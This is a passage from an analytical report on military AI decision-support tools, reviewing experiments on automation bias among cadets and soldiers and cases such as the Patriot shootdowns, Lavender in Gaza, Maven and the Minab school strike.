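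The hump is good evidence about switching but weaker evidence about bias, because half of the advice was right and switching was then correct. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the 20 per cent switching rate at the bottom of the scale as aversion and the 16 per cent rate at the top as balanced judgement. Switching rates alone cannot support that distinction, since the best-informed people switched least.

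Some support comes from a separate measure of accuracy. Among participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn counted how often the algorithm's advice led someone to correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. Corrections made up about half of these changes among people with little background in AI, and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Few people were at the top of the scale, though. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

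Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft wrong later switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Perfect scorers switched about 20 per cent of the time when the algorithm was well tested and 16 per cent when it was still in testing. Participants who distrusted AI in general took little notice of how much the algorithm had been tested. If soldiers react the same way, publishing a tool's test results may do little to persuade the officers who most doubt it.

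The average participant got 53 per cent of the practice aircraft right, and guessing would have got 50 per cent. Many participants apparently could not do the task. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, but a trained analyst looking at a familiar kind of vehicle has more to lose.

### West Point cadets on the same task

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

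The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and 33 of them (14 per cent) answered both quiz questions correctly. They were keener on the technology but also more worried about its dangers. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 27 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 points.

Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and failing to switch to a right one as algorithm aversion.

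| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

On both measures of automation bias, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the machine's advice. The two groups look almost identical on aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

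### Shares of all rounds and rates of error

The table allows two calculations of how often the machine's advice misled cadets. Dividing the 20 switches by all 516 rounds gives 3.9 per cent, but that total includes rounds in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Right and wrong advice were equally likely, so about 258 of the cadets' rounds had wrong advice, and cadets were misled in 7.8 per cent of those. The equivalent figure for the public is 18 per cent (143 of about 796 rounds).

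Kahn and colleagues get similar figures, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, from a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice. The regression adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The uncertainty is considerable, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

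A commander needs to know what share of a tool's wrong recommendations officers follow, because their mistakes as a share of all recommendations also depend on how often the tool errs. Suppose officers follow 8 per cent of the wrong recommendations. They will make 40 such mistakes per 1,000 recommendations if the tool is wrong half the time, but only four if it is wrong one time in twenty. The officers are equally gullible in both cases, and the number falls only because the tool errs less often.

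The aversion figures are harder to interpret, because a person whose first answer already agrees with the machine has no reason to switch. As a share of only the rounds in which the machine's advice was right, aversion comes to about 89 per cent for cadets and 90 per cent for the public, but this does not show that almost everyone ignores correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues say they limited this test to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The design would produce about 524 rounds of AI advice from 236 cadets, given five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, and the table has 516. The aversion counts therefore seem to include many cadets who agreed with the machine from the start.

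The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often each group accepted the machine's corrections. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the machine's correct answer differed from the cadets' in about 59 rounds, and they accepted it in 29, or about half. It differed from the public's in about 382 rounds, and they accepted it in 78, or about a fifth.

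By the same method, cadets gave up a correct answer in about 10 per cent of the rounds where the machine wrongly contradicted it, and the public did so in about 35 per cent. Time pressure probably changed the accuracy of first answers, so these estimates could be well off. Still, they show that the two groups could have nearly identical aversion figures even if cadets were much better both at resisting bad advice and at accepting good advice.

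Calling the refusals "aversion" also assumes that participants should have followed the AI's advice. The AI was right half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. Anyone who could identify the aircraft would have done best to ignore it. Participants didn't know this, and it is reasonable to give more weight to a well-tested system than to an untested one. Even so, the experiment shows how people treat a useless tool that has been described favourably, and they might respond differently to one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

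### Did training make the difference?

Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the young members of the public switched at nearly the same rate for both (11.7 against 11.4). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to the cadets. Caring more about an adviser's testing than about whether it is a machine is a good habit. West Point tries to teach it, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 year was leadership alongside machines.

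The comparison does not isolate the effect of that teaching. West Point selects its students, and they may have taken a survey from their course director more seriously than the online panel took one from a stranger. The students were also much better at the task. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill.

If lessons about AI explained the difference between the groups, people with more AI background should also have made fewer errors within each group. Kahn and colleagues found no such pattern, but they used a regression that tested for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall like the one in the nine-country sample.

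The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022, before chatbots had become common, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the aircraft task had not changed and most people still knew little about AI. But by 2025 many young people had used chatbots and seen them give wrong answers in a confident tone. Surveying a new public sample in 2025 would have removed this doubt.

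Even if the training worked, most soldiers have not had it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz described the cadets' training as "probably not representative of the average military right now". He still thinks the results show that such training could reduce automation bias.

### Approving a strike

The Israeli experiments came closer to a real targeting decision. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI decision support system that a military had used for targeting, and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the design as an experimental survey in which participants assess simulated intelligence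 about a target, from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the machine because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because they could be held to account.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he ran with colleagues in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. They found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

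The role of collateral damage fits other research on algorithm aversion, which has found that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risk is high. A commander may reasonably want a person to answer for a strike that could kill a family. But if the machine were better than the analysts at telling an occupied building from an empty one, this reluctance would be a mistake, because the commander would be choosing the less accurate source where accuracy could save the most lives.

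Officers' preference for one source over another also doesn't show whether they trust either too much or too little. Suppose human analysts and a machine each recommend 100 false targets, and officers approve 40 of the analysts' and 30 of the machine's. The officers favour the analysts, but they have still approved 30 strikes recommended by the machine that they should have refused. An experiment can show whether officers trust the machine too much only if it includes recommendations known to be right and others known to be wrong, and counts the approvals of each.

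Approval may also depend on who reviews the recommendation. According to a reader's summary of some of the paper's tables, posted as a comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), men, political conservatives and people with stronger feelings of vengeance towards the adversary approved more strikes. If this is right, two officers on consecutive shifts could treat the same recommendation differently for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

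### What explanations do to trust

More detail about the basis for a recommendation closed the gap between machine and human sources. According to the reader of Schneier's post, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each proposed strike. Shandler and his colleagues conclude that such explanations reduce aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation.

More trust helps only if it goes to the right recommendations. Suppose a tool proposes 100 targets, of which 80 are genuine. Without explanations, officers approve 60 per cent of both the genuine and the false targets, or 48 genuine and 12 false. The developers then add explanations, which could have two results.

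| | Genuine targets approved (of 80) | False targets approved (of 20) | Total approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation reassures | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Explanation helps officers check | 72 | 4 | 76 |

An explanation that reassures officers reduces aversion about as much as one that helps them, and a researcher who counted only total approvals could hardly tell the two apart. But the reassuring explanation has led officers to approve three more strikes on false targets, while the helpful one has prevented eight such strikes.

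An explanation's effect on trust probably depends on what it contains. An analyst can compare three dated photographs of the same radio vehicle outside the building with other pictures, but has nothing to look up if the explanation is only "pattern of life consistent with a command post", even though that sounds informative. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs push users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

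Even good evidence can mislead if the software has selected it. The software may show an officer three items that support a strike but omit a fourth that counts against it, such as a report that the radio vehicle left yesterday. The officer can guard against this by asking the software for evidence against its recommendation, or by having a second analyst search the sources without seeing what the software selected.

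### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels on a video feed change decisions to shoot. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most in their third year. Almost half had taken a university course in military ethics.

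Each trainee played a gunner who used a remote weapon to protect colleagues on reconnaissance. Trainees were briefed that both armed civilians and enemy fighters were in the area, so carrying a weapon did not by itself make someone a target. They had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and could move a crosshair and click to shoot. In one series, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels like those of commercial object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

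The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly, and accurate labels did no better than false ones. The object the person carried mattered much more, and in the cabin clips trainees did far worse when it was a camera. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person held a rifle and about 29 per cent when the person held a camera. Trainees usually shot the person with the camera, and a correct label did not noticeably help.

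In the clips where trainees most needed correcting, the machine's labels were correct, but the trainees seem to have ignored them. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that labels will protect civilians.

In the other series, by the same calculation, trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time on average, which left little room for accurate labels to help. False labels could still have lowered their accuracy, but apparently did not.

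A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest effect. In the sharper cabin clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, with a standard error of 0.21 on the model's scale. For a decision that people get right half the time, the data are compatible with a correct label raising or lowering that rate by about ten percentage points. If labels had that effect in a real army, they would save many lives or cause many deaths.

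Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and suggest that some decided to ignore the labels altogether. If so, the warning replaced too much trust with too little. A gunner who hears only that a tool makes mistakes cannot tell whether one label in a thousand is wrong or one in three, so ignoring the tool is simple and defensible. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people habitually trust their own eyes over unfamiliar technology.

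### Why participants did not simply defer

Participants in the aircraft and gunner experiments could see the evidence for themselves. A cadet could compare the wing with the guide, and a trainee could look at the person's hands. An officer given a forecast or a finished plan usually cannot check it this way.

Kahn and colleagues calculated their main error rates using only rounds in which participants could check the advice. This was reasonable, because it would be unfair to blame a cadet for missing a feature that isn't visible in the picture. But it also excluded the rounds where people most needed help. In the nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more often when the task was harder, so the easier rounds probably understate how much people rely on a machine when the picture is poor.

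The order of events may also have protected participants from relying too much on the machine. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so they had to change their minds to follow it. On a Maven screen, the yellow box is already there when the analyst first looks. An analyst who agrees with it has no earlier judgement to abandon and may never form one. Hiding the box for the first few seconds would make the task more like the experiments, but it would slow analysts who have thousands of detections to review.

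High stakes may make people more careful about relying on a machine, while time pressure may make them less so. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on the machine when a strike would do the most harm. But being careful takes time, which a tired analyst with a queue of detections may not have.

The experiments were short. Participants judged ten aircraft or twelve clips, and the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. At the pace of XVIII Airborne Corps's exercise, a thousand decisions an hour, twenty analysts sharing the work would each judge 600 detections in a 12-hour shift. An analyst who checks the first ten carefully may be less careful by the end of the shift.

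The tools were also unreliable or came with a warning. The aircraft adviser was right half the time, and the Australian trainees knew that the labels might mislead them. Armies try to buy more reliable tools, and people tend to watch those less closely. An analyst may become less watchful after a detector has been right for three weeks, an effect that a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce.

No lives depended on these answers, and the participants knew they were in a study of machines and killing, so they may have wanted to appear thoughtful. That could help explain the contrast with Gaza, where human checks reportedly lasted under a minute, according to press accounts relayed in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. In a war, superiors may also demand a certain number of targets, a pressure that people don't face when they answer a survey or watch a video clip.

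The safest conclusion is that people do not always defer blindly to a machine's label. When they have their own view of the evidence, a clear question and only a few cases to judge, many resist the machine's advice, sometimes even when it is right. How people behave on a night shift at a corps headquarters is still unknown.

### What the experiments have not tested

None of the four tested errors of omission. In the aircraft experiments, the adviser either made a recommendation or was unavailable, and Kahn and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design. To test for such errors, researchers could show analysts a long series of satellite pictures in which the software marks most of the launchers but misses a few, then compare how many of the missed launchers they find with how many analysts without the software find.

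All four experiments also asked for a yes-or-no judgement about an object or a strike, and none asked participants to weigh forecasts or compare courses of action. The Army War College player's defence of Donovan's flawed plan is only an anecdote, but it suggests that fluent text may be more persuasive than a box drawn on an image.

The cadets and trainees had little experience of command, so Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, mid-career and late-career officers, and other services. They also suggest testing whole teams, because staffs work in groups and procedures may cause errors that have nothing to do with individual psychology. If a brigade's standing instructions require analysts to pass on every detection scored above 0.9, even a sceptical analyst will pass on false ones.

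The experiments also did not follow people as they learned how a tool behaves. An analyst who works with the same detector for two months might learn when it fails, or might stop checking its results. To find out, researchers would need to give soldiers a tool that is usually right, tell them how each case turned out, and then make the tool worse without warning.

The value of training would be the easiest of these gaps to fill. An army could randomly assign half of an incoming class of analysts to a course on the tool's errors, then test everyone with the same mixture of right and wrong advice. A few hundred decisions on wrong advice in each group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the public. The researchers would also need to count how often analysts in each group accepted correct advice that contradicted their first answer. Otherwise, a course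 that taught analysts to reject all advice would look like a success.

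## What has happened when forces relied on machine recommendations in war?

In war, crews have fired on friendly aircraft that a computer had mislabelled, and missiles have hit a school that an old record listed as part of a naval base.

Four things can go wrong, alone or together, when forces rely on machine recommendations. The model may misread good data. The data may be false or old, so that even a perfect model produces bad recommendations. Commanders may set overly permissive rules, such as a low standard of proof or a high limit on civilian deaths. The person who approves the output may miss an error or reject a correct recommendation. These failures need different remedies, since retraining a model does not correct an old database entry.

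### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one by features such as speed, height and course. The version used in Iraq classified objects by rules that programmers had written and did not use machine learning. In spring 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

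On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because of a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed that a missile was coming straight at them and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

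A British board of inquiry published its findings in 2004. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the much narrower threat from Iraq. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing in self-defence on a misclassified friendly aircraft. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them.

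The crew had completed their training, in which the army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The person who approved the shot did roughly that. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. All four kinds of failure therefore contributed to the Tornado's loss.

The operating mode mattered more on 2 April, when a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the launchers were on standby and an officer ordered them made ready as a precaution. But the system was in its automatic firing mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired two missiles without anyone having decided to fire.

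In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the Patriot missile system had performed in the Iraq war. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

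The base rate is the share of everything a tool examines that is what the tool is looking for. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so the base rate of hostile aircraft was zero and every aircraft a Patriot crew labelled hostile was friendly. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, an error rate that could look excellent in a test report.

The board recommended giving operators more control, along with better identification equipment and a shared picture of the airspace. More control helps only if the operators have some reason to doubt the computer. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, criticised training that consisted largely of drills. A crew that has practised only the standard response will probably give it even when the computer is wrong.

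### The USS Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The crew had to interpret these readings, and several of them reported a fighter descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case in which a crew overrode a machine's correct identification, but the investigation supports a slightly different account, because the system had not labelled the aircraft an airliner.

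One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its officers had received warnings about Iranian fighters, so the mistaken report fitted what they expected. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, which made the error harder for a colleague to notice.

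In the airliner case the data were right, and the failure came from the people and from how the system displayed its readings. An officer who concludes from the Tornado case that crews should distrust the computer would draw the opposite lesson from the airliner. In both cases a crew under threat had minutes or less to decide, and fired before anyone reconciled the conflicting evidence.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

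Israel's ground headquarters used several decision support systems in the war that began in October 2023. The lawyers Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin describe three of them in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024). The Alchemist sends alerts about nearby threats to unit commanders' tablets. Depth of Wisdom mapped Hamas's tunnels, including their depth and thickness. The Gospel recommends targets to brigade and division commanders, who can check them with human analysts' help.

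The magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported on another system, Lavender, in April 2024. Lavender marks people, whereas the Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and flagged as many as 37,000. The officers said that early in the war some of them spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

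At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. An officer who checked only the target's sex would have caught very few of these mistakes, even with five minutes per name.

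The reported errors seem to have come from the data as well as the model. Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. It could also flag someone who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. If there was no record that the phone had changed hands, an officer who checked only the file would not find the error.

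The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. The accounts differ most on what happened in practice. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on an examination despite this requirement, and outsiders cannot inspect the records that would show how long they took.

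The rules on acceptable civilian deaths were at least as important as the software. +972's sources said that in the first weeks commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. In December 2024 a *New York Times* investigation described an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The limits had usually been much lower in earlier campaigns. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct was lawful.

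A strike that kills 15 neighbours of a correctly identified junior fighter may involve no error in the model or the data. Shehabi and Lubin quote an Israeli intelligence source from an earlier +972 article: "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." If that is true, better predictions would not have saved those civilians, because commanders already knew roughly how many would die. Commanders also decide how high a score a person needs before an officer treats them as a target.

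Shehabi and Lubin argue that the number of civilian deaths suggests Israel had not calibrated its tools to minimise harm to civilians. The death toll alone cannot establish this, because a well-calibrated tool used under permissive rules could produce the same toll as a poor tool used under strict rules. Their case for disclosure is stronger, because nobody outside the Israeli military can tell which was the case without knowing the tools' error rates and the limits that applied at the time.

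### Ukraine's faster guns

The clearest example of software that helps ground units directly is GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that takes a target report from a drone or a scout and assigns it to a suitable gun nearby, much as a taxi app assigns a driver. Press reports in 2022 said the time from report to shot had fallen from about 20 minutes to about one, but they relied heavily on the people behind the program.

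A battery that saves 19 minutes can hit vehicles that would otherwise have driven away. But most of this saving comes from communication and arithmetic, which gunners can check. It is evidence for connecting observers to guns, but it offers little help in deciding whether a commander should trust a machine's assessment of the enemy. The reports also don't give the share of shots that hit the intended target.

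Machine learning has a larger role in Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that the program detects about 12,000 pieces a week, or roughly 70 an hour. This figure measures output, and it may count the same lorry more than once if several cameras film it. It does not include vehicles the software missed or false detections that analysts threw out.

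Camouflage limits what such software can find. Matviyuk, a developer at the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because Russian troops hide them. He was talking about drones, but a headquarters program that searches drone footage has the same problem. An officer who assumes a wood is empty because the program found no targets there would make an error of omission.

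Maven showed a similar weakness in Pentagon data from 2024 that Air Force Times cites. It identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Vision models have improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven in 2026. But the corps was already using Maven for much of its targeting at the time, which suggests that even a mediocre detector can be useful if it searches far more ground than people can and people check what it finds.

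Ukraine has not published anything comparable to the Tornado inquiry about a machine recommendation that went wrong, so its successes are much easier to find than its mistakes.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The American air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Reports differ on the role of Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder relays reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A source told The Independent that Claude helps staff get through large volumes of intelligence reports,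 and that humans are responsible for choosing targets.

A thousand targets in 24 hours would be one every 86 seconds. However, planners usually list fixed sites such as naval bases long before a war, so the staff could have checked many of the targets in advance if Maven mostly ranked sites already on those lists. They would have had only hours to check any new ones it found. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how the US military used Maven, and the figure of 1,000 does not show how many of the targets were new.

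Text from a language model can also prompt forces to act. During the war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that the military began planning a response. The report was false, and somebody had used AI to produce it. A false report like this may reach a headquarters as finished intelligence, without the evidence that would expose it.

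### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 people who died, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Although this was not a ground battle, it matters to land commanders because army headquarters use the same tool, Maven, and take targets from similar databases.

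No published official finding establishes whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Within two weeks, a preliminary US military inquiry had concluded that American forces were responsible, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Egypt Independent reported that an officer from outside Central Command then led an independent review and submitted an initial report in April, but that Central Command held on to it. An official told KEYT that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not release the findings before the November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them since.

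Most public information about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts agree most closely about the data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US databases still listed the site as military. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some analysts had noticed these changes, but that the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, attributes this partly to computer systems that did not exchange data, so targeting staff missed an analyst's note.

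Central Command officers then used the outdated data to create the strike's coordinates, according to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, officers are supposed to verify them with newer imagery. The laws of war also require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

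Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the software's alerts were correct and people overrode them. The haste came from the schedule, since the school had stood there for years and nothing about the site required a hurried check.

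Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early speculation about AI wrong. By the autumn, officials familiar with the inquiry had told Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence, misclassification of the site and compressed timelines. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

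These accounts are less contradictory than they look, because "reliance on AI" could mean several things. A vision model might have misread an image of the playground and labelled the site a military base. Maven might have given a high rank to an existing database record, passing on an error that people had made years before. Staff might also have skipped the usual checks because a target in Maven looked already verified. The reported details fit a combination of bad data and skipped checks better than a misread image, but only the full inquiry could rule out a model error. We can responsibly conclude only that officials have blamed AI in part and that the Pentagon has not published its reasons.

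The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this would not establish what role AI played, since a human can approve a bad recommendation.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can worsen the effects of false intelligence it did not create. Software that can rank thousands of database entries in a day makes it more likely that somebody will act on a wrong one. It can also search the same database for old entries much faster than analysts can. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that such platforms let planners choose which data to use, flag how recent the data are and request further checks. It concludes that using old data would have been a preventable failure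 by the people who set the system up.

Central Command appears to agree that software can help. After the strike, it tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compares each target record with last month's satellite image could well have detected the playground. Somebody would still have had to act on the alert, and at Minab, if CNN's sources are right, people ignored the alerts they had.

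### What Congress has been able to find out

Members of Congress have struggled to learn more than the press. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reports that in March, 120 Democrats asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and whether a human had then verified the target. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, senior members of the House Armed Services Committee said they had no clear picture of AI's role in the war. The chairman, Mike Rogers, was not looking for that level of detail and said, "My plate is full already."

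Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The hearing was probably the one that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, had announced on what military AI means for human rights and civilian protection.

The Tornado case supports the witnesses, because a crew approved that shot and did not prevent the mistake. But nobody can tell from such cases how often approval does prevent one, because when an analyst rejects a false target, no one dies and no one holds an inquiry. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

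### The missing comparison

Secrecy limits the evidence more in some cases than in others. The inquiries into the Tornado and the airliner published findings detailed enough to trace several causes for each. For Gaza and Minab, most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to shift blame away from a colleague or from a machine that their organisation has just bought. This difference in evidence does not show that modern failures have simpler causes than older ones.

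Armed forces also made these mistakes before they had such software. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, in an attack meant for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but US targeting databases still had its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The case closely resembles Minab, but it does not show whether AI makes such errors more or less common.

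To judge how software affects targeting mistakes, an army would need to compare similar targets that staffs chose with and without it, and count both the rate and the number of mistakes. Suppose a staff without software approves 100 targets and gets three wrong, while a staff with software approves 1,000 and gets ten wrong. The error rate falls from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, but the number of wrong targets more than triples. Whether the software improved the campaign would depend partly on what striking the 900 additional targets achieved.

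The Pentagon's unpublished report may well explain what happened at Minab, including whether Maven nominated the school as a target or only displayed an old record of it. But even a thorough investigation of one strike cannot establish an error rate for the thousands of others in the same campaign, and no army appears to have published such a rate. Calculating one would require counting the recommendations that people rejected, the targets that the software missed and the strikes that nobody investigated because no outsider complained.

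## Does human approval keep the decision in human hands?

A human crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and a person probably approved the strike on the school in Minab. Armies still treat human approval as their main safeguard against bad recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers have neglected decision support tools because they wrongly assume that software leaves human judgement intact if it only gives advice.

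An officer who approves a machine's recommendation makes a real decision if they have seen the alternatives, examined the evidence and feel free to refuse. But if they click "approve" because forty more items are waiting, they are mostly accepting the machine's choice.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human control can make things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. Under the Navy's flight manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. People agree on what a good launch is, and engineers can test the computer repeatedly. But deciding whether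 to shell a house beside an enemy position also means deciding how much danger to civilians is acceptable, which no test can settle.

### Three options out of forty

In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes how software can settle a choice before a commander considers it. Talbert uses "triage trap" to mean a workflow in which the software determines which options reach the commander.

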